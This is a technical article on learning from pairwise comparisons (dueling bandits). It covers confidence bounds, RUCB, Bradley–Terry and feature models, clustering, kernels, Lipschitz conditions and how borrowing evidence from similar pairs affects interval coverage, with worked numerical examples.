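# Side information in learning from comparisons: similarity-based confidence bounds and when extra feedback hurts

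## Confidence intervals from direct comparisons

Learning from comparisons finds out what a person prefers by showing two options at a time and asking which is better. It is used in search engines, recommender systems and tuning language models to a user's taste. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) note in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that absolute scores are hard to collect and often biased. By contrast, most people can pick the better of two search results fairly easily.

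K candidates make K(K−1)/2 pairs, and when K is large, most of those pairs are never compared. Side information is anything besides the outcomes of direct comparisons, such as features of the candidates, similarities between them, ratings, or the time a person takes to answer. It can partly make up for missing answers, but only with an assumption about how it relates to them. How much it adds depends on how much direct comparisons (answers about the pair in question) can establish on their own.

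### The task

A system has K candidates, called "arms" in the research literature. The preference probability p(i,j) is the chance that a person chooses arm i over arm j in one comparison. p(j,i) is 1 − p(i,j), and p(i,i) is 1/2. The K-by-K table of these probabilities is the preference matrix, which the system doesn't know at the start. Each round, it picks one pair and sees one answer. Answers are noisy, so if p(i,j) = 0.7, the person still picks j three times in ten on average.

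The dueling bandit problem is how to choose the pairs well under these conditions. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) sets out the usual assumptions that the probabilities stay fixed and that each answer is independent of the earlier ones. Both assumptions fail when the person answering gets tired or changes their mind.

The usual target is the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other candidate more than half the time. This can differ from the Borda winner, the candidate with the highest average win rate. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 69.5% compared with 51% for X. A Condorcet winner may not exist, since preferences can form a cycle.

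A system's performance can be measured by the number of questions it asks before it can name the winner, or by its regret, the accumulated loss from showing candidates worse than the winner while learning. If Δ(k) is the amount by which the Condorcet winner's chance of beating k exceeds 1/2, then a round that shows i and j adds (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2 to the regret. For example, if the winner beats i 60% of the time and j 70% of the time, showing i and j adds 0.15. Regret is the better measure when the person has to use what the system shows while it learns, as on a search page. In a short interview that comes before any real use, the number of questions matters more.

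### The interval from counts alone

Suppose the system has asked about i and j n times, out of t questions in total. The simplest estimate of p(i,j) is the win rate, the share of those n comparisons that i won. The interval around it is

win rate ± √(α · ln t / n).

The second term is the half-width, the distance from the centre of the interval to either end. In it, ln t is the natural logarithm of the total number of questions asked about all pairs, and the designer chooses α to set how cautious the interval is. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of n because the errors in independent answers partly cancel, so halving it takes four times as many answers. It also grows very slowly with t while no new questions are asked about a pair. By design, this growth eventually sends the system back to neglected pairs.

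Suppose a person has answered 100 questions, ten of them comparing candidates A and B, and chose A in six of those ten. With α = 0.51, the half-width is √(0.51 × 4.605 / 10), or about 0.48, so the interval runs from 0.12 to 1, after capping the upper end of 1.08. A might therefore lose to B almost nine times in ten, or never. The interval is wide partly because the formula is cautious, but the textbook 95% interval for six wins in ten, with a half-width of about 0.30, also has 1/2 well inside it. If A's win rate stayed at 0.6, the cautious interval would need about 350 answers on this pair, out of 1,000 in total, to exclude 1/2.

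How far such an interval can be trusted depends on its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. An interval is calibrated when its coverage matches the stated level. For a single pair, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that a win rate from n independent answers misses p by more than a with probability at most 2·exp(−2na²). Setting a to the half-width cancels n and gives a bound of 2·t^(−2α), which is about 1.8% for A and B.

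The calculation takes n as fixed in advance, and in practice it isn't. The system decides whom to ask about from earlier answers, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that this can bias the win rate. A candidate that loses its first three comparisons with some rival and never meets it again keeps a win rate of zero there. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in the first version of *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, got round the problem by adding up the chance of a miss over every value n could have had, and over every pair. Up to t terms of size t^(−2α) come to about t^(1−2α), which shrinks as t grows only if α is above 1/2. Their result is that, with probability above 1 − δ, every interval contains its true value at every time after

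C(δ) = ((4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α−1)).

The exponent grows without bound as α approaches 1/2. The table gives the formula's values for 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, alongside the half-width for A and B.

| α | Half-width for A and B (n = 10, t = 100) | Questions before the guarantee starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | never |
| 0.51 | 0.48 | about 10^351 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 600,000 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 78 |

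So at α = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the guarantee takes effect far too late to be useful. At α = 2 it takes effect early, but the interval is too wide to rule out much. The intervals may still hold in practice, because the proof adds up worst cases and is very loose. Someone judging such a system should therefore check coverage by experiment rather than rely on the theorem.

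Wang, Sun and Li (2025), in *Preference is More Than Comparisons*, prove their coverage theorem for α above 0.5 but run their main experiments at 0.1, where the theorem does not apply. For a pair with a true probability of 0.6 and exactly ten answers, the binomial distribution implies that the interval misses the true probability about 10% of the time at α = 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 0.51. A 10% miss rate may be tolerable for a single pair, but across thousands of pairs it produces many wrong intervals, regardless of the regret curve.

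### Choosing the next question

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) is a standard way of using these intervals to choose which question to ask next. It uses only their upper ends. The upper end u(i,j) is the win rate of i over j plus the half-width, which is the highest value of p(i,j) that the answers still allow. In the version from *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014), each round goes as follows.

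1. Compute u(i,j) for every ordered pair, and set u(i,i) to 1/2.
2. Put in a pool every candidate whose upper bound is at least 1/2 against all the others. These are the candidates that could still be the Condorcet winner. If the pool is empty, take a candidate at random as champion.
3. Otherwise choose the champion from the pool. A candidate that was once the only one left in the pool, and has stayed in it since, is the favourite and gets the place half the time; the others share the other half equally. With no favourite, all have the same chance.
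4. As opponent, take the candidate j with the highest u(j, champion), breaking ties at random.
5. Ask the person, and add the answer to the counts.

Optimism favours the candidate in the second step and the rivals in the fourth. In the second step, a candidate drops out only after clearly losing to another, not for lack of evidence. In the fourth, the champion faces the rival with the highest upper bound on its chance of beating the champion. That bound can be high because the rival really does tend to win or because the pair has been compared only a few times. In the first case, another comparison may show that the champion is not the best, and in the second, it narrows a wide interval.

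The upper bounds for A and B are 1.08 and 0.88. Both are above 1/2, so these bounds remove neither candidate from the pool. If A becomes champion, B's bound as a challenger is 0.88. A candidate that has never been compared with A has a bound of 2, because the algorithm counts any division by zero as 1, so it ranks ahead of B.

The champion can also end up as its own opponent. Since u(c,c) is 1/2, this happens only when every rival's upper bound against the champion has fallen below 1/2. Comparing the champion with itself yields no information, but it adds no regret if the champion is the Condorcet winner. A real product should stop asking at this point and show the champion.

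This works well in the long run. Zoghi and colleagues proved that regret grows in proportion to K log T, where T is the number of rounds, even though the matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries. They also tested RUCB on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search-ranking features, with click behaviour simulated from a standard dataset. On average, it accumulated less than half the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest of the earlier methods they tried, but those runs lasted 4.5 million rounds. The K log T result also describes only late behaviour. Busa-Fekete and colleagues write the full bound as K² + K log T, and the K² term dominates early on.

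### A hundred candidates, two hundred questions

A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so 200 questions can cover at most 200 of them, about 4%, and leave at least 4,750 with no answer. With one answer per pair, the confidence interval for each covered pair has a half-width of 1.64, which is wider than the whole range of probabilities. With ten answers per pair, the 200 questions cover only 20 pairs, each about as uncertain as A and B. Wang and colleagues simulated this case with 100 candidate designs and 200 rounds. RUCB did poorly, as did a second count-based method that picks pairs by random sampling.

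Choosing better questions would not solve this problem. Saad and colleagues restate a lower bound on the number of questions any procedure needs to reliably identify the Condorcet winner for every preference matrix that has one. If each of the 99 losing candidates loses to its strongest opponent 60 to 40, and a 5% chance of error is allowed, the bound is about 4,000 questions on average, twenty times the budget.

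Their own procedure does save questions on some matrices. When the winner is nearly tied with several rivals, proving that it beats each of them takes many questions, and it can take fewer to show that each rival clearly loses to some other opponent. The system must first find those opponents, which also takes questions, and Saad and colleagues show that no method can avoid this. So the 4,000 is a lower bound for this case, but only for procedures that must handle every matrix. A system that can rule out most matrices in advance may need far fewer answers.

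### Bradley–Terry and misspecification

The most common way to rule matrices out is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each candidate one score, s(i), and assumes that

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between two scores. Equal scores give 1/2, and the larger the gap, the closer the probability gets to 0 or 1. Only differences between scores matter, so 100 candidates need 99 numbers, compared with 4,950 for the unrestricted matrix. The scores also give estimates for pairs that the system never asked about. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A must beat C about 69% of the time. Many systems compute the scores from features of the candidates.

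A confidence interval can exclude the true probability if the model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions don't match how the data arise. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can produce this cycle. With equal numbers of answers on the three pairs, the best fit gives all three items the same score and sets every probability to 1/2. As answers accumulate, the interval narrows around 1/2 and eventually excludes the true value of 0.6. Zoghi and colleagues found such cycles among their 64 ranking features. Random subsets of these features, whatever their size, still had a Condorcet winner more than 97% of the time, but the chance that a subset could be put in one consistent order fell rapidly as it grew.

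The effect of a wrong assumption depends on the number of answers, and a model that makes one can still be the better choice when answers are few. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with ten types of sushi or ten cars, Wang and colleagues found that count-based methods had lower regret than three Bradley–Terry methods that use features. They blame misspecification, which is plausible, but they did not test whether the fault lay with the logistic form or with the way the scores depended on the features. With 100 candidates and 200 rounds, the Bradley–Terry methods did better than the plain counts. The simulated preferences in that case came from a logistic function of score differences, so that part of the model was true by construction.

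### Width and centre

Side information can change both the width and the centre of the interval for A and B. The width changes because the system treats the pair as though it had more than ten answers, or as though fewer values of p(A,B) were possible. The centre changes because the extra evidence enters the average and can move it from 0.6, either closer to the true value of p(A,B) or further from it.

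The system can compute the new half-width exactly, but it cannot compute how far the centre has moved from the true value, since that would require knowing the true value. The narrower the interval, the smaller the error in the centre that makes it miss the true value. Suppose p(A,B) is 0.6 and borrowed evidence moves the centre to 0.7. With the old half-width of 0.48, the interval still contains 0.6. With a half-width of 0.08, it runs from 0.62 to 0.78 and misses it.

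## Choosing a structure: features, groups or distances

An answer about candidates C and D is evidence about A and B only if something connects the two pairs. The connection can be features that all the candidates share, groups whose members are treated alike, or a distance, if nearby candidates are assumed to have similar scores. If the assumed structure is right, regret grows with a smaller quantity than the number of candidates K, such as the number of features or groups. A few answers are rarely enough to check whether the structure is right.

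### Scores computed from features

Suppose that d numbers describe each candidate, and write x_i for candidate i's list of features. A linear feature model gives i the score θ·x_i, which is each feature times its weight, added up. The preference probability is then

p(i,j) = μ(θ·(x_i − x_j)),

where the link function μ turns a score difference into a probability. With a logistic μ, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores computed from features. The weights in θ are the only unknowns, and they are the same for every pair, so an answer about one pair is also evidence about others. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, allow any increasing link for which μ(z) and μ(−z) add up to 1. They also assume that the features and weights are bounded and that the slope of the link never falls below some positive number κ.

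The system fits θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the answers so far most probable. How precisely this determines a score difference depends on which features the earlier comparisons varied. A d-by-d matrix keeps the record:

V = I + Σ (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ.

The sum runs over past comparisons, and x and y are the features of the two candidates in each. The identity matrix I is a starting value that makes V invertible before there are any answers. The uncertainty about i and j is the norm of x_i − x_j under the inverse of V:

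√((x_i − x_j)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x_i − x_j)).

Multiplying this by a constant gives the half-width for the score difference. The constant grows with the number of features and with 1/κ.

Suppose there are two features, and A and B differ by one unit in feature 1 only. We use only the ten answers about A and B and ten about other pairs that also differ by one unit in feature 1 only. Each answer adds 1 to the first diagonal entry of V, so V = diag(21, 1). The uncertainty about A and B is 1/√21, or 0.22, compared with 0.30 from their own ten answers. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by one unit in feature 2 only is still 1, as it was before the first question. The table gives both uncertainties now and after one more question about either kind of pair.

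| Difference between the two candidates | Now | After one more question on feature 1 | After one question on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.74 |

After twenty questions on feature 1, another adds almost no information, while a single question on feature 2 reduces the uncertainty about every pair that differs in it. The main practical advantage of a feature model is that it shows which question would be most informative.

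The values in the table are not half-widths in probability. For A and B, the effect is the same as if all twenty answers were about that pair. If 12 of the 20 favour the candidate with more of feature 1, the estimate stays at 0.6, and the textbook 95% half-width falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

The guaranteed half-width is larger, partly because of κ. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, where even a large change in score hardly changes the answers. If score differences never exceed 1, so that probabilities stay between 0.27 and 0.73, then 1/κ is about 5. If they can reach 4, a probability of 0.98, then 1/κ is about 57.

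All of this holds only if the model is right. V depends on which questions the system asked, not on the answers, so the uncertainty shrinks just as fast when the answers don't fit the model. Suppose the person also cares about something that no feature records, and the candidate with more of feature 1 wins eight of the ten borrowed comparisons. The pooled win rate is then 14 out of 20, or 0.7. With 20 answers, the textbook interval still reaches down to 0.5. With 200 answers in the same proportions, it runs from 0.64 to 0.76 and misses a true p(A,B) of 0.6.

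### Choosing questions with a feature model

MaxInP (Saha, 2021) keeps the candidates that no other candidate clearly beats, then compares the pair with the largest uncertainty among them. CoLSTIM (Bengs et al., 2022) adds random noise to the estimated scores and picks the candidate with the highest result as its first. It then picks the opponent with the best optimistic estimate against the first candidate.

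VACDB, the algorithm of Di and colleagues, works in layers that each demand more precision than the last. In layer ℓ, it asks about pairs whose uncertainty is above 2^(−ℓ). When none are left, it drops the candidates whose estimated scores are too far behind the leader and moves to the next layer. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

d·√(Σ σ_t²) + d,

where σ_t² = p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer in round t. The variance is at most 1/4, so the worst case grows as d√T over T rounds, and no method can improve on that rate. When the answers are nearly certain, the bound falls to about d. A person with firm preferences is therefore cheaper to learn from. The saving should be largest early on, since a system that has narrowed the field compares near-equals, and those answers are close to coin flips.

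K does not appear in these rates, so a thousand candidates with two features are about as easy as a hundred. The difficulty depends instead on the number of features relative to the number of questions. For 200 questions, √T is about 14, so with 14 features d√T is about as large as the number of rounds, and the bound guarantees very little. A system that can ask only a limited number of questions therefore needs a handful of features that are known to matter, rather than a long list copied from a product database.

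A linear score can't represent some preferences, for example a person's liking for medium-sized text over both small and large. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces θ·x with a neural network trained on the comparisons. The first candidate is the one the network scores highest. The second has the highest score after a bonus for uncertainty relative to the first or, in another version, the highest randomly drawn score. The uncertainty has the same form as before, with the gradients of the untrained network in place of the features. The regret bound replaces d with an effective dimension, which measures how many directions these gradients really vary in.

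Verma and colleagues prove that the intervals cover every score difference with high probability, but only if the network is wide enough. Their error term contains the factor m^(−1/6)·T^(4/3), where m is the number of units in each layer. They need this term to be at most about 1/T, so m must grow at least as T^14. For T = 200 questions, that is around 10^32 units, before counting constants. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any network that could be built, and the coverage of a real network has to be tested.

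### Groups of candidates and groups of people

Merging candidates is the simplest structure. If 100 candidates fall into ten groups of ten, there are 45 pairs of groups to compare, and then 45 pairs of candidates within the best group. That makes 90 pairs instead of 4,950, so 200 questions allow about two answers for each. While the system is choosing between groups, the K log T in RUCB's regret becomes G log T, where G is the number of groups. But if it never compares candidates within the best group, it keeps showing candidates that are worse than the winner, and regret grows in every round.

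The winner's group also has to beat the other groups. Suppose the system compares two groups by showing a random member of each. The Condorcet winner beats every candidate outside its group 70% of the time, but the nine others in its group each beat outsiders only 45% of the time. The group's average win rate is then (0.70 + 9 × 0.45)/10, or 47.5%, so it loses to every other group and the system discards it, along with the best candidate. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because they only confirm that the group loses on average.

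A simple condition prevents this. Suppose the group members' chances against any given outsider differ by at most ε, and the winner beats every outsider with probability above 1/2 + ε. Then every member beats every outsider more than half the time, and so does the group. The example fails this condition because the spread is 0.25 and the winner's margin is only 0.20. A designer who isn't sure of the spread should form smaller groups, or use groups only to decide what to ask first and never to rule candidates out.

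Two methods use groups without treating their members as identical, though both learn from rewards, which are numbers observed for one candidate at a time. Gore and Chaporkar (2025), in *Clus-UCB*, assume known groups whose members' average rewards differ by at most a known threshold. Each candidate's upper bound then depends on the others in its group. They show that this knowledge lowers the minimum regret any method can achieve in the long run, and that their algorithm comes close to the new minimum. Carlsson and Dubhashi (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms*, use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option from its current probability distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. They apply it to groups as well as to candidates, and their regret bound depends on the quality of the grouping. Neither result applies directly to comparisons,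 where a candidate's win rate also depends on its opponents.

A system that serves many people can group the people instead. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) combines grouping with features. It pools the comparisons from everyone in a group into one matrix V, so each person benefits from questions that others answered. The system doesn't know the groups at the start and has to infer them from the answers. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) states the assumption that people in the same group have exactly the same reward function and people in different groups have different ones. Similar tastes are therefore not enough to put two people in the same group. Pooling makes sense when each person answers only a few questions and tastes fall into a few types. For someone with unusual taste, it produces a narrow confidence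 interval around other people's preferences.

### Similarity as a weight

Sometimes there are no obvious groups, but we can measure how alike two candidates are. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (Sui, Yue and Burdick, 2017) describes such a case in electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, which can help paralysed patients stand. The implant had about 43 million possible settings. Clinicians could not reliably score how well a patient stood, but they could compare two attempts in the same session.

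Their algorithm, CorrDuel, gives every remaining candidate partial credit for each comparison. The credit depends on a similarity r between 0 and 1, which in the clinic was the correlation between the electric fields that two settings produce. If i beats j, candidate k's number of comparisons rises by

(r(i,k) + r(j,k)) / (1 + r(i,j)),

and some share of that counts as a win. The share is larger the closer k is to the winner. Suppose k has similarity 0.9 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, and these two have similarity 0.3 to each other. Then k gets 0.92 of a comparison and 0.85 of a win. A candidate with similarity 0.05 to both gets only 0.08 of a comparison. The algorithm drops a candidate when its average win rate is clearly below that of the leader.

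Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, only candidates within ε of the best remain after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(με²), where μ is the smallest similarity between any two candidates. The bound does not depend on K, but a single candidate unlike the others can make μ very small and the bound very large. The proof also assumes that the partial credits are unbiased, meaning that on average they match what real comparisons would have shown. The formula does not guarantee this. It was reasonable to hope for it with electric fields, since settings with similar fields should act on the same nerves, but similarity between two product descriptions is weaker grounds for it. The augmented confidence bound of Wang and colleagues also counts related comparisons by weight, but applies the weights to pairs.

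### Kernels

A Gaussian process replaces fixed credits with a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at two candidates are correlated before any answers come in. A common choice is exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 0.2, the correlation is 0.88 at a distance of 0.1, 0.61 at 0.2 and 0.04 at 0.5. An answer about one candidate therefore has a large effect on the estimates for its close neighbours and almost no effect on those for distant candidates.

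*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) models each candidate's chance of beating the best candidate in this way. In each round, its algorithm, KernelSelfSparring, draws two random functions from the current distribution, compares the top candidate of each, and updates the distribution with the result. It can also draw more functions to compare several candidates at once. Early on, the opponents are not the best candidate, so the algorithm counts a win over a weak rival as evidence of quality. This error should fade as the draws settle on good candidates.

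In simulations on a smooth test function with 30 candidates, the algorithm had lower regret than two other kernel methods. On a second smooth function, with 64 candidates, it had lower regret than the one method it was compared with. Smoothness was built into both tests, so they don't show how the algorithm performs when the kernel is wrong. Sui and colleagues prove regret of order K log T / Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two candidates, but only for the version without a kernel. They also assume that preferences are close to linear in the candidates' quality. For the kernel version, they only conjecture a rate that depends on the kernel's dimension instead of K.

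Their experiments also used a noise variance of 0.025. The variance of a yes-or-no answer at even odds is 0.25, ten times higher. The search may work well with the smaller value, but the bands around the estimates will probably be too narrow to serve as confidence intervals. Anyone who uses such a method for its intervals, not just its choices, should set the noise variance to match that of the answers.

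### Lipschitz conditions

A kernel makes similar scores likely for nearby candidates, while a Lipschitz condition strictly limits how much their scores can differ. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that the scores of two candidates never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that the slope of the link stays between two positive numbers, the larger of which is Γ. For the logistic link, Γ is 1/4. If a candidate A′ is at distance 0.2 from A, then p(A′,B) is within 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of p(A,B). Ten answers comparing A′ with B can therefore be used to estimate p(A,B) with a bias of at most 0.05.

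Comparisons make it hard to use this to rule out whole regions, because a 70% win rate against a weak opponent can't be compared directly with 55% against a strong one. Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, therefore compares every region with the same reference candidate during a round.

1. Start with the whole space as one region.
2. Compare random members of the region with the reference candidate. A region with sides of length r needs 16·ln(T/δ)/r² comparisons, where δ is the allowed chance of error.
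3. Discard the region if its average falls more than 2r(1 + Γ) below the best average from the previous round. Otherwise, split it into smaller regions and repeat.
4. At the end of the round, take a new reference candidate from the best small region.

Regret grows as T^((z+1)/(z+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here z is the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover the near-best candidates grows as the regions shrink. The rate is √T for z = 0, T^(2/3) for z = 1 and T^(3/4) for z = 2. Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a better rate for a linear link, where the preference probability is 1/2 plus half the score difference.

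The constants matter more than the rate when questions are scarce. With T = 200 and δ = 0.05, the first region needs 133 comparisons, and that region is still the entire space. Choosing a new reference takes another 133, which exceeds the budget of 200, so the algorithm falls back on the random candidate it started with. This method is for systems that learn from many thousands of clicks. For a short interview, the Lipschitz condition may still help limit how far to trust a borrowed answer.

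Someone has to supply Γ and the scale of the distance. If Γ is too low, the algorithm may discard the region that contains the winner. If Γ is much too high, the algorithm keeps bad regions for longer and regret goes up. Setting Γ too high is safer than setting it too low, because the algorithm asks more questions but doesn't discard the winner.

### What separate scores can and cannot save

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in most cases, assuming a Bradley–Terry model without features does not greatly reduce the number of questions needed to find the best candidate. This holds even though, for 100 candidates, the model has 99 unknowns instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs.

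"Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Don't Help" ranks candidates by average win rate, which puts the Borda winner first. In a Bradley–Terry model, the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner. The paper's algorithm does not use this model. It compares each undecided candidate with random opponents and counts wins until the confidence intervals separate. The number of comparisons it needs is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over the candidates, where the gap is the difference in win rate that decides a candidate's place. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form for algorithms that may assume Bradley–Terry or a similar model with one free score per candidate. If all the pairwise win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, such an assumption reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

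Counting unknowns is misleading because the simple algorithm estimates one win rate per candidate, not 4,950 probabilities, and the model likewise has one score per candidate. Either way, learning about a candidate takes comparisons that involve it. Suppose one of 100 candidates beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the others are equal. With a 5% chance of error, the bound of Heckel and colleagues comes to about 3,700 questions on average, even for an algorithm that correctly assumes the model, which is far more than a system limited to 200 questions can ask.

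The exception is a person whose answers are almost always consistent. The constant in the lower bound is 0.164 if every probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. If they range from 0.01 to 0.99, the constant is below 0.00001, and the bound is too weak to rule out anything of interest. With such consistent answers, finding the best candidate is close to sorting a list, which takes on the order of K log K comparisons, while counting wins takes on the order of K² log K.

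Free scores also have a drawback when the model is slightly wrong. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten candidates and replaced a growing share of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random ones. Their counting algorithm kept working, but two other algorithms, which rely on the model or on consistency conditions it implies, needed many more comparisons and often gave wrong answers.

The model may still be useful for narrowing intervals. The theorem is about finding the ranking, not about estimating p(i,j) for pairs the system never asked about, and win counts alone cannot provide those estimates.

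Shared features are different because they prevent the scores from varying independently. With two features, two weights determine all 100 scores, so a comparison between A and B can reveal much about the score of a candidate that the system has never shown. The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for every possible list of scores, and a feature model rules out nearly all of those lists. The model loses this advantage if it has too many features. For example, if every candidate has its own yes-or-no feature, d equals K and the scores can again take any values.

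What the features describe also matters. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models using features of the prompt, with separate weights for each model. A comparison on one prompt then helps predict how the same two models compare on another prompt, but it gives no information about a third model. With 100 candidates and two features, there are about 200 unknowns instead of two. This is the right choice if candidates have strengths that no common description captures, but it does not solve the problem of too many candidates.

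### When the baseline drifts

The methods so far assume that preferences stay fixed. *Leveraging Similarities in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Eldowa, Rahier and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose the losses in each round, requiring only that similar candidates have similar losses. A tree represents the similarity, with broad groups near the root and single candidates as leaves. Each level has a limit on how much the losses of two candidates can differ if their branches split at that level.

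If the system sees one loss per round, worst-case regret still grows as √(KT), even when the system knows that the losses are similar. For 100 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the theorem applies even if all the losses in a round lie within 0.03 of each other. In that case it guarantees only that worst-case regret is at least about 2, so it establishes the growth rate without showing that the regret is large.

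The reason is that all candidates' losses rise and fall with a shared baseline. Suppose Q's loss equals the baseline, which is 0.30 in the first round and 0.70 in the second, and P's loss is always 0.02 higher. A system that observes only P's loss in the first round and only Q's in the second gets 0.32 and 0.70, so P looks much better. If it observes both losses in the same round, the baseline cancels and the difference is 0.02 each time.

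The algorithm of Eldowa and colleagues uses such differences. It draws one candidate from its current distribution, picks a level of the tree at random, and draws a second candidate that shares the first one's group just above that level. It observes both losses and uses the difference to update the smaller group that contains the first candidate. The second observation isn't free, since the regret includes the average loss of the two. In the bound, an effective number of actions replaces K:

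K_eff = (Σ σ_j·√n_j)²,

where n_j is the number of groups at level j and σ_j is the largest difference in loss between candidates that part ways there. For ten groups of ten, with differences of up to 1 between groups and 0.1 within them, K_eff is (1 × √10 + 0.1 × √100)², or about 17. Seeing only one level per round raises this to about 35 if the algorithm picks both levels equally often, which is still well below 100. But if members of a group differ by as much as outsiders do, K_eff is 173 before that increase, and ignoring the groups would give a better bound.

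This is consistent with the results for feature models. Eldowa and colleagues note that linear models can do better than √(KT) even with one observed loss. A limited number of weights constrains the losses much more than requiring neighbours' losses to be close.

The positive result also does not extend to ordinary comparisons. A shared baseline cancels if the choice depends only on the score difference, but the learner in Eldowa and colleagues' setting sees both loss values, while a person choosing between two options reveals only the winner. The noise in such a choice is largest when the candidates are nearly equal. With a linear link, a difference of 0.02 means that the better candidate wins 51% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 answers to tell this from an even split. Two observed losses would show the difference at once, because the noise in their difference is small when the candidates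 are similar.

The rates differ too. With a zooming dimension of 2, Sharma and colleagues' lower bound for comparisons with a linear link is T^(3/4). Eldowa and colleagues reach √T in up to two dimensions when the system sees both losses, but their result requires the losses to be close in every round, not just on average. A system that asks for two ratings in the same sitting could subtract one from the other, but the ratings would meet this condition only if the person's mood shifts both together and each has little noise of its own.

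## Adding weighted comparisons from similar pairs

Suppose the person in the running example has also compared two other candidates, C and D, 20 times and chosen C 14 times. C resembles A, and D resembles B. The augmented confidence bound of Wang and colleagues adds these 20 related comparisons to the ten direct ones between A and B. A dependency weight w between 0 and 1 sets how much each related comparison counts. Let w be 0.8 for C and D. In practice, the person or a language model would supply this value.

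The method uses no scores, so it can represent cycles that a Bradley–Terry model cannot. But the assumption it needs about how the two pairs are related is stronger than it looks.

### The pooled estimate and its half-width

Let n be the total number of answers in the pool, direct and related. A direct answer has weight 1 and a related answer has weight w. The factor η (eta) is the average weight:

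η = (number of direct answers + sum of the related weights) / n.

The estimate of p(i,j) and the interval around it are

(direct wins + related wins) / (η·n) ± (1/η)·√(α · ln t / n).

With no related answers, η is 1 and this is the interval from counts alone. The calculation below is for A and B, with α = 0.51 and t = 100 as before.

- There are 10 + 20 = 30 answers, and their weights add up to 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26, so η = 26/30 = 0.867.
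- The estimate is (6 + 14)/26 = 0.77, up from 0.60.
- The half-width is √(0.51 × 4.605 / 30) / 0.867 = 0.32, down from 0.48.

The interval now runs from 0.45 to 1, with the upper end capped down from 1.09. It is as narrow as an interval from η²·n = 22.5 direct answers, so adding the 20 borrowed answers has about the same effect as adding 12.5 direct ones.

The new estimate is odd, though, because at 77% it is higher than both A's 60% win rate against B and C's 70% win rate against D. This happens because Wang and colleagues count each related win in full and apply the 0.8 weight only in the denominator. In effect, they treat C's 70% as evidence that A beats B 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of the time. An ordinary weighted average would also multiply C's wins by 0.8, giving (6 + 0.8 × 14)/26 = 0.66.

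### The coverage theorem

That treatment follows from their coverage theorem's assumption that a related comparison is a win with probability w·p, where p is the preference probability of the pair whose estimate uses it. If A beats B 60% of the time and the related pair, C and D, has a weight w of 0.8, then C must beat D 48% of the time.

Under this assumption, the direct answers have mean p and the related answers have mean w·p, so the plain average of all n answers has mean η·p. Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent answers even when their means differ, so it bounds the error of this average. Dividing the average by η gives an estimate of p and turns an error of a into a/η, which is why 1/η appears in the half-width. With a = √(α · ln t / n), the chance that the interval misses p is at most 2·t^(−2α), the same bound as for direct answers.

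The rest of the proof follows the earlier one by Zoghi and colleagues and gives the same guarantee for α above 1/2. The starting time C(δ) is also the same, so borrowing comparisons from similar pairs doesn't make the guarantee start any sooner.

### The algorithm, IPEA-RUCB

IPEA-RUCB puts the augmented bounds into RUCB. It works as follows.

1. Before the first question, link similar candidates in a graph and sort them into groups, which may overlap.
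2. In each round, go through every ordered pair (i,j). Look up the related pairs on file for it, add their answers to the direct ones, and compute the estimate and the upper bound.
3. Choose a champion and an opponent as in RUCB, using the augmented upper bounds.
4. Ask the person, and add the answer to the direct counts.
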